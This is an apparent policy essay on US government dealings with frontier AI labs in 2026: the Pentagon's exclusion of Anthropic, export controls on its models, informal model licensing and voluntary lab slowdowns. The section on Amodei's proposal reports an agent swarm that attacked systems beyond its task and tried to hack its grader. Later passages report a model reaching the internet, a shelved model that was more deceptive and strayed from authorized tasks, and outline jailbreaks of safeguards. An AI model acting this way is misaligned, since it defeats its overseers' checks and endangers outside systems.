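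Four weeks later, a D.C. Circuit panel sided 2–1 with the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "had ample support" for finding a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

The different wording of the two laws explains part of this split, since the 2018 law doesn't mention an adversary. But the courts also interpreted the same events differently. Katsas gave weight to times when Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Lin had examined one such episode, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin noted that Amodei had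 told the Pentagon, before it acted, that Anthropic didn't object to that use.

Katsas and Lin disagreed about motive. Katsas concluded that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for the company's views on regulation, while Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a critic. The announcements support Lin, because Trump and Hegseth spent much of them on the company's politics and "arrogance", and the boycott went far beyond what would protect military software. Katsas is more convincing about the narrower decision to remove Claude from the Pentagon's own systems. A commander could reasonably worry about relying on a supplier with different ideas about which missions were acceptable, even if that supplier had never sabotaged anything.

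The D.C. Circuit's decision has worried other companies. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling even though Congress's own wording indicated different threats.

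Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in late November.

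For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work on them. Lin's order blocks the wider campaign, including the ban across civilian agencies and the boycott, but it leaves the military free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out. The government is likely to fight that order as well.

### Would a slow lab get the same treatment?

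None of the demands Lin describes concerned the pace of Anthropic's research, and the company could have met them all by signing a new contract.

Those who expect a slowdown to meet the same response can point to the reasons officials gave. Hegseth objected that "unelected tech executives" wanted a veto over military operations. An official could say the same about an executive who decides how quickly the country's best AI improves. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who defines the line between safe use and "strategically necessary use", and predicts that the state's position will harden once a model becomes indispensable. Those who expect the same response can also point to how quickly the administration acted, going from a meeting to a government-wide ban in three days.

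But excluding a company is a poor way to speed up its research. Anthropic pays for its chips and researchers partly out of revenue, so losing several billion dollars would be more likely to slow it down. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because OpenAI and xAI were willing to replace it. If officials feared that America was falling behind China and Anthropic had the best models, excluding it would punish the lab whose progress they most wanted.

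Excluding Anthropic makes more sense as a warning to other labs. If Lin is right that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, they may have cared more about what rival labs would conclude than about the effect on Anthropic. Trade associations told her court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 people working in AI warned that the measures would discourage open debate about AI's dangers. A lab considering a slowdown might be just as wary, although the government has never said it would penalize slow research.

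The D.C. Circuit's ruling would give officials only limited help against a slow lab. Katsas's central concern was that the Pentagon couldn't be sure Claude would "perform as needed and intended", and taking longer over the next model doesn't make the current one less reliable. But suppose the Pentagon wrote a fixed schedule for new models into its contracts, called the schedule essential, and excluded a lab that refused it. Katsas's free-speech reasoning would favour the Pentagon, because the lab would have lost the work for rejecting a contract term. The Pentagon would still have to explain how a missed schedule amounted to manipulating a product.

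Anthropic had become less willing to slow down by then. Axios reported that around the time of the ultimatum, the company revised its safety policy to delay dangerous development only while it believed it had "a significant lead". Axios linked the change to competition, and the Pentagon isn't known to have asked for it. A lab with that policy might speed up as soon as a rival came close, before the government could order it to.

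### An order to end human review

In a hypothetical case, the president invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA), and the Commerce Department gives a leading lab 30 days to stop requiring human approval before its AI systems run experiments.

A priority order wouldn't be enough, because the government isn't buying the experiments. Officials could instead order a product, such as a model that reaches a certain test score by June, without stating that the lab would have to take people out of the loop to meet the date. If the lab replied that it couldn't deliver before September, a judge would have to decide whether that was an honest estimate for an invention that didn't yet exist.

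The allocation power gives the government a better argument. The government could argue that a data centre is a facility, and that it stands partly idle during safety reviews. If a ten-day experiment includes a day of review, the machines are unused a tenth of the time. The lab would reply that the order doesn't allocate anything, because the data centre keeps the same owner and does the same work, and the order only forbids a safety check. Courts have become reluctant to find sweeping new powers in old, general laws, and the lab would ask for evidence that a Congress worried about shortages of steel and aluminium meant to let presidents decide how scientists check their results. The lab would probably have the stronger case, though judges often defer to the president in a war.

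An early suspension could matter more than the final ruling. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after it sued, while the D.C. Circuit took 200 days to decide and left the designation in force during that time. If the American lead is about three months, a ruling after 200 days would come too late to help either side. An early suspension could let a lab keep its reviewers during the period when the government most wanted them gone, but without one the lab would have to drop them for months, even if it eventually won.

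A government would struggle to enforce an order to invent faster, because nobody can measure how quickly a lab ought to make discoveries. It could more easily enforce an order to drop a particular step, such as waiting for a person to approve experiments, because an inspector could check the AI agents' logs to see whether the lab still did this.

The inspector couldn't guarantee speed. The lab might replace the day of human review with a day of automated tests. Each experiment would then still take ten days, and the country would have lost a safeguard without getting faster research. The lab could also run fewer experiments at once, or postpone its next training run for technical reasons that outsiders couldn't easily dispute. Officials could ban each of these, but they would soon be making research decisions themselves, which is close to taking control of the lab.

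The DPA also doesn't stop employees from resigning, and losing the people who understood the experiments might slow the lab more than their reviews did.

Officials would also take on responsibility for the result. The DPA protects a company from liability for damage caused by obeying an order. If an unreviewed experiment went badly wrong, the lab could show the written order to stop reviewing. Few officials would want to sign such an order when they could instead offer a competitor that had already dropped human review a contract with a generous bonus for early delivery. The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within a few hours.

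## When national security slowed the labs: the model controls of mid-2026

In June 2026, a binding order from the US government led Anthropic to take its two best models off the market for nearly three weeks. Officials who had spent 2025 urging the industry on had begun to worry about who would use its products.

### How Mythos changed views in Washington

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it gave the model only to selected technology companies and organizations that maintain critical software. The programme, Project Glasswing, let them use Mythos to find and fix flaws before criminals or foreign spies had anything as capable.

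Officials had little reason to care who was first to use an ordinary chatbot, but it matters a great deal who first gets access to a model like this. Attackers who get it first can break in through flaws that nobody else knows about. If defenders have it a month earlier, they can repair many of the flaws it finds before attackers can use them.

The Cairo Review argues that by withholding Mythos, Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. It also mentions reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese systems. The government therefore wanted to use the model itself while keeping it from others.

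By early May the White House's cyber office was drafting a framework that would require the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department had just announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The labs were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic coordinator, suggested vetting new models before release "just like an FDA drug", as Just Security recounts. Under such a system, a company would need government approval before selling a model.

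### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but he called off the signing hours beforehand because he feared the order would slow American companies in their race with China. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) says that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, and other technology leaders had reportedly phoned him. The May draft already ruled out compulsory licensing, but its voluntary review could last up to 90 days. Tech Policy Press notes that the final version cut this to 30.

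Trump's 2 June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) describes this as a month of vetting before public release, but the order puts the month before release to the trusted partners. A lab that releases in stages might therefore take much longer than 30 days to reach the public.

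The relevant section of the order does not authorize a mandatory licence for "the development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. The order also sets up a clearinghouse in which agencies and companies divide the work of finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

The White House presented all this as help for the industry. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it promised rapid deployment of "the best and safest tech" and said it did not pick winners and losers. In a post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding, it denied conducting any oversight of AI models, which it called overreach that would chill free speech and innovation. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS three days after the signing, concluded that supporters of acceleration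 still had the upper hand.

That was a fair conclusion from the text alone. The test measures hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at AI research but poor at breaking into computers. The 30 days are also counted back from the release date, so a lab can use a new model in-house for as long as it likes.

### The export controls on Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against hacking and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

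At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, the company received a directive under the export-control rules. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the directive barred every foreign national, including the company's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The letter gave no details of the security concern.

The order barred only foreigners from using the two models, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. It could comply only by shutting everyone out, which meant completely withdrawing a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A lab that already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept its American business.

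Over the next two weeks, Anthropic negotiated with the government and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. On 26 June, officials let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

As the dispute ended, Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, and prompt warning of serious ways around those safeguards. It also promised to set up teams to work on government priorities and to set aside a "significant" amount of computing power for official testing and research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, in Fortune). A US official said more bluntly in Axios'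 *Behind the Curtain* that the controls had been effective in ensuring that Anthropic "worked with the administration".

### Disputed reasons

The best-supported explanation is that researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (Wheatley, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it. Anthropic confirms that the directive followed a report from Amazon. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

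Anthropic disputes that this was dangerous. It ran the same tasks on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but it named the models and outsiders could repeat the test. It also reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, judged both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

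Officials had another reason to be nervous. On the day of the launch, Xander Davies of the UK's AISI wrote that the institute's team had built a jailbreak within hours and, after two more days, had sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task. He also described "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak, which would allow a wide range of harmful uses. Anthropic replied that nobody had completed one. An official who read both statements could reasonably have expected a universal jailbreak soon.

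Suspected Chinese access is the other main explanation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* covers a report that it was "partly" the reason. The order's ban on foreigners fits this explanation, since it wouldn't stop an American criminal with a jailbreak. But export law is about foreigners whatever the worry is, so officials who wanted a model withdrawn quickly may have used it because it was the power they had. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic had blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, which points toward the jailbreak, because a better filter wouldn't have undone a theft or exposed a Chinese user. The Cairo Review also says Chinese access was unlikely to have been the main cause.

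Other theories are less flattering. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people say Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that the administration was continuing its feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. That theory is harder to believe because OpenAI received similar treatment two weeks later.

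Sacks wrote that the White House had first asked Amodei to repair Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei declined. Anthropic disputed this criticism. If Sacks is right, the government went from a request to a legal order in less than a week. An order to stop selling a product is easier to enforce than an order to invent one faster, because a company can comply within hours and anyone can check that it has.

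### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it first released the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the government had requested it. According to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026), OpenAI also said that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

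Nobody has produced an order that compelled OpenAI to wait. But the company had just seen Anthropic lose its best product overnight, and a delay of about two weeks was minor by comparison. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) concludes from the episode that the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

The administration then reportedly began dictating which companies could have the newest models, a decision that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC reported this on 17 July, citing two people familiar with the matter (reprinted in ChinaTechNews, 2026, as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*). The clearinghouse from the June order had opened that week under the name Gold Eagle, and one source said it would put the White House in charge of approving access.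 Another said the labs would need explicit government approval for each partner in their early-release programmes. A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* repeats these claims but takes them from CNBC, so it doesn't corroborate them. The evidence for government control over customer lists is therefore limited to two anonymous sources, and there is an official denial. The evidence for control over release dates is much better, because OpenAI and Anthropic both described it publicly.

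### Whether this amounts to licensing

In August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by Adam Conner, who leads its technology policy work. Conner argues that no single step created a licensing system for frontier models, but that the steps add up to one because the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who can have it early, and when the public can have it. He sees the export controls on Anthropic as an unspoken threat to any lab that turns down a "voluntary" request.

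This argument comes from the political right as well as from Trump's opponents. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, recalls that its author argued when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would in practice work as compulsory preapproval. The author considered the events of June proof of this.

The administration's denial rests on the text of the order, which explicitly rules out a mandatory licence. The order also couldn't have created one. Just Security points out that a permit system would need a new law or an existing statutory power, that courts would soon block one that had neither, and that the order cites no such power.

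This was not a true licensing system, because OpenAI would have broken no law by launching GPT-5.6 to everybody on 26 June without permission. But a lab considering whether to ignore a request would have to assume that a directive like the one Anthropic received might arrive a few days later, so in practice it would ask permission anyway.

An informal system also lacks the protections of a licensing law, which would normally publish its criteria and let a company appeal. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August and still hadn't published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Only the participating companies, which include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia, can read it, according to an article that quotes the AI Now Institute. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for Lawfare,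 Conner (2026) writes that outsiders still couldn't tell which models the framework covers, who can see it, or whether it stops labs from sharing models with other governments.

Secrecy makes favouritism hard to detect. Conner imagines a president who names his own party's national committee a trusted partner before an election but leaves out the other party's, or who holds up one company's model while letting a competitor his family has invested in go ahead. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model, with public disclosure and court review. On the day it received the directive, Anthropic similarly wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

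Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a hacking test would help attackers and let developers tune their models to it. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a simple threshold, as the government already does for computer chip exports, so that developers at least know whether the review applies.

### Orders to speed up the government's own use

On 5 June, a week before the export controls, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) says earlier administrations slowed the pace with "undue bureaucracy" and sets a goal of a "decisive and enduring AI advantage" over all adversaries. It tells agencies to make the most advanced frontier models available to their staff "without delay". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days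 to change their purchasing rules so that their staff would no longer have weaker models than the public.

The memorandum is more consistent with the June controls than it first appears. In both, the government wanted its own people to get the strongest models quickly, and people it didn't trust to get them later or never. Early access under the executive order serves the same purpose, since the government sees a model up to a month before any outside partner.

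Two of the memorandum's provisions could affect a lab that wanted to slow down. Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or restrict an AI system that the military depends on. This requirement follows from the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant waivers of up to a year. One of those policies is access without delay, so a lab that kept withholding finished models from the government could lose its contracts. It would be harder to use this provision against a lab that handed over every model it had but took longer to develop the next one.

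The memorandum also offers careful labs some help. The NSA and other agencies are to work with willing companies to protect their models from theft and distillation, and agencies are to prioritize research on making AI reliable and controllable.

### Slower releases, continued research

None of these measures required a lab to stop training models or using them for research. The directive against Anthropic came closest, because it covered the company's foreign staff. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that some of the people who built and maintain the Mythos models are foreign nationals. As an illustration, if foreign nationals made up a quarter of the research staff and worked at half speed without the new models, the lab would have lost a little more than two days of research over 19 days.

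Release controls also slow research a little in indirect ways, though nobody in the government seems to have wanted that. In the month before Fable 5's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its hacking safeguards by moving people from other teams. It also can't run its own experiments on the computing power it promised for government testing. And a lab without a product to sell loses revenue that would have paid for chips.

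The effect of a delayed release on the American lead depends on how one measures the lead. If every American release came a month late, comparisons of publicly available models, such as Raschka's, would show a lead about a month shorter. The lead in private models wouldn't shrink and might grow, because Chinese labs can't distil a model they can't use.

Critics still blamed the controls for helping China. RANE warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, pointed out that the administration had made exports of American AI a priority and had then told an American company to cut off its foreign users. A foreign business that lost Fable 5 overnight has good reason to prefer an open Chinese model, because the US government cannot cut off its access to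 a model it has already downloaded.

On 17 July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which performed almost as well as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. "This is how you lose the AI race", Sacks wrote, warning that the rest of the world wouldn't follow American rules "if we bog ourselves down". The controls can't explain how good Kimi K3 was, because Moonshot must have done most of the work before 12 June. Still, Sacks's objections had influence. His call in May had reportedly helped to stop an order that asked for 90 days of voluntary review. By July he was attacking delays of two or three weeks that had hardly affected the labs' research.

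The June episode also reversed the roles in the test case. Anthropic thought its model was safe enough to sell and the government disagreed, so the government was never asked to accept a lab's own decision to slow down. Officials were worried about what foreigners or criminals might do with the model. Neither the June order nor the directive dealt with the danger from a lab's own AI systems, which is what worries a lab that requires human approval of its research.

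## How Washington answered the labs that slowed down in 2026

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for a deliberate slowdown in making AI models more capable. President Trump rejected the idea within two days. His former AI adviser, David Sacks, told the labs they were free to slow down but should stop asking the government for anything in return. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its strongest models for eleven days, and in November Anthropic postponed its next main training run. No official is known to have tried to prevent either step.

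### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that two things had changed his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an alarming incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" that scored its performance.

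Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved just as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, the danger begins between March and September 2027, so a slowdown would have to start soon to help.

Amodei also said he hadn't supported a pause when others proposed one in 2023 because the models of that time couldn't deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He compared studying them to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, so he thinks extra time is now valuable.

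He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each lab gives a team of outsiders, such as the testing organization METR, the kind of access an employee has. They check that the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
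3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones and find ways to check that everyone complies.

The first step, accepting embedded evaluators, doesn't require the government's help, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Anthropic also wanted governments to require other companies to accept them. Coordination among labs could break competition law, so it might need the government's permission, and a deal with China needs US diplomats.

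Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs more time without sacrificing commercial advantage or America's lead. The commercial claim is plausible, because if all American labs slow down equally, none loses customers to another. The claim about America's lead holds only if China slows down too or something else holds it back.

Some of Amodei's biggest rivals supported the proposal. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as supporters, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as having indicated agreement. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown. Agreeing that everyone should slow down didn't commit any of the supporters to do it first.

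### Trump's reply

When reporters asked Trump about the proposal at his resort in Doonbeg, Ireland, he said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way. According to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), he accepted that AI needed some regulation but gave no specifics, and he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" that he didn't identify. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) interpreted that phrase as describing the people who were asking for a slowdown.

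On 14 September Trump spoke by phone to a conference in Los Angeles while Huang was on stage. He called the concerns "a hoax" and said robots weren't going to take over the world. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* reported that he wrote online that the only safeguard the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". He also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy".

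These remarks are as clear a call for speed as any president has made. Trump rejected new rules and an industry-wide slowdown, but he didn't tell Anthropic to train its next model sooner or mention a penalty for a lab that took its time. He also didn't address Amodei's argument that a badly controlled swarm could do great damage whichever country had built it.

### Sacks's reply

On 13 September, Sacks wrote that he supported the labs' "decision to be responsible" if their unreleased models were frightening enough to justify slowing down, but he told them to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that, as the companies at the frontier, they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to build it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks opposed suspending antitrust law "so you can form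 a cartel". He also opposed replacing product liability, the rule that companies pay for harm their products cause, with a government approval process.

Sacks suspected the labs of acting in their own interest. He said the proposal smacked of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules that hold back newcomers, and that the labs faced huge lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's complaint, because if strict regulation would bankrupt the leading labs, they can't be asking for it to protect their position.

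Liability gives a lab a selfish reason to be careful, and Europe is making that reason stronger. From 9 December, EU law treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But liability works only if somebody is harmed, the harm can be traced to a particular lab, and the lab can pay. A botnet that did hundreds of billions of dollars in damage could leave a lab owing more than it can pay. Amodei replied in his November essay that AI needs regulation as well as liability, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the passage approvingly in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

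Sacks also questioned whether METR is independent of the labs it evaluates. His concern is reasonable for embedded evaluators in general. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. An evaluator invited by a lab can stay only as long as the lab allows, unless a government makes the access compulsory, as Amodei wants.

Sacks had complained in July that government delays would make America lose the AI race. His September position, that the lab in the test case may slow down, is consistent with that because he objects to the government imposing a delay, not to a company choosing one. No one near the president has come closer to answering the test case's question. Sacks stopped being the White House's AI adviser in March, though, and now chairs a council that advises the president on science and technology, so his opinion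 carries influence but doesn't bind the Pentagon or the Justice Department.

### The antitrust question

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument.

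Amodei's proposal for labs in democracies combines shared safety standards with a limit on the rate of progress, and the law would probably treat the two differently. Companies in many industries write safety standards together, and labs could probably agree on how to test a model for hacking ability. The limit looks much more like an agreement to hold back output, since the labs would be promising each other not to improve their products too quickly.

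This makes Sacks's advice harder to follow than it sounds. He told the labs to agree among themselves not to build superintelligence, but not to ask for a waiver. He may think such an agreement would already be legal. But a customer or competitor who disagreed could sue for triple damages, and a post by a presidential adviser would not protect the labs in court. An exemption passed by Congress would protect them, and a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act might too, if the administration approved one.

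One reason to refuse an exemption is that a pact among the leading labs could protect them from competition with one another and with smaller rivals, while customers wait longer for better models. Another is that the labs could use safety meetings to discuss prices. Congress or the Justice Department could reduce these risks by exempting only specific measures, such as a waiting period, and requiring the labs to publish their agreements.

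Without an exemption, each lab can still legally adopt a waiting period on its own and hope that the others copy it, as long as the labs don't arrange this among themselves. But a lab that can't get a promise from its rivals risks being the only one that waits. *Pacing the Frontier*, which lab employees signed, described this problem in July.

The government also has more reason to fear a joint slowdown than a slowdown by one lab. Suppose Anthropic is one month ahead of the next American lab and three months ahead of the best Chinese one. If Anthropic stops work, the American lead falls from three months to two, and stays there as long as the next lab keeps pace with China. If every American lab stops, the lead disappears in three months. An official who cared only about the national lead could therefore let any one lab slow down but refuse to help the labs slow down together. This matches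 what Washington did, although the reason Sacks gave was his objection to cartels.

### The White House Accord

Amodei kept his access to the president after his essay. On 27 September Trump told reporters he was about to have dinner with Amodei, as Finley (2026) reported in *Trump said he would dine with Anthropic CEO amid mounting AI debate*. Two days earlier, an appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

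On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, the company's president Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

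1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and they should keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
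4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

None of the four layers addresses how fast a company develops models. A company could comply whether it trained a new frontier model every month or waited a year. The layers might still slow a lab down indirectly if a board committee insisted on fixing a fault before the next training run, but that would be the company's decision. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could discuss waiting periods at those meetings, but a two-page voluntary pledge can't exempt them from antitrust law.

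The accord creates no legal duties, but its measures could be turned into law later. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to promote the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

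Their reactions reflect how little of Amodei's plan the accord contains. Amodei wrote in November that the accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That overstates the similarity, because an auditor who visits to check whether controls work may see much less than an evaluator who is there every day and can watch a training run go wrong. The accord also contains nothing that would let labs limit their progress together. On global coordination, the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded.

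Trump also threatened penalties for rogue AI agents in a TIME interview published around the same time, according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). If he meant it, a lab would have one more reason to take its time before releasing agents.

### The December deadlines

The accord gave no dates. The administration's AI task force, which calls itself the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December it met the six companies and announced a timetable (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and publish a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim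 for its independent board committee to have met.

The pledges are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Anthropic plans to begin its postponed training run as early as January, and an auditor hired on 31 December could hardly have examined the company's controls by then. If the government had wanted audits to set the pace of development, it would have tied the start of training to a completed audit.

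Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo justifying Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Michael attended the meeting with Anthropic's representatives three days after the company announced its slowdown, so the delay could easily have come up. But according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House's statement addressed the accord's timetable and recent AI discoveries about cryptography. The article doesn't mention Anthropic's delay or the pace of research.

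### What the labs slowed, and for how long

| Slowdown | What slowed | How long | Official reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Two weeks | None known |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | None known; OpenAI signed the accord during the pause |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November | None known |
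| Anthropic, next model | Pretraining, the main and longest stage of training | At least six weeks, from November to January | No public objection; officials met the company three days after the announcement |
| Anthropic, waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in capabilities research | 14 days per model, as an experiment | No public objection |

OpenAI announced the August pause on the 18th, according to Axios. The company's November article, *Managing frontier AI risk*, gave the dates of the September pause. That pause was more an emergency stop than a deliberate decision to slow down, since OpenAI was responding to a model that had reached the internet. It ended after eleven days, and OpenAI now runs its frontier training without live internet access.

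GPT-6.1 Astra is a delayed release, which affects customers more than research. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, explained that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had a better-behaved successor on the market by November, so it probably lost a month or two of sales and little or no research progress.

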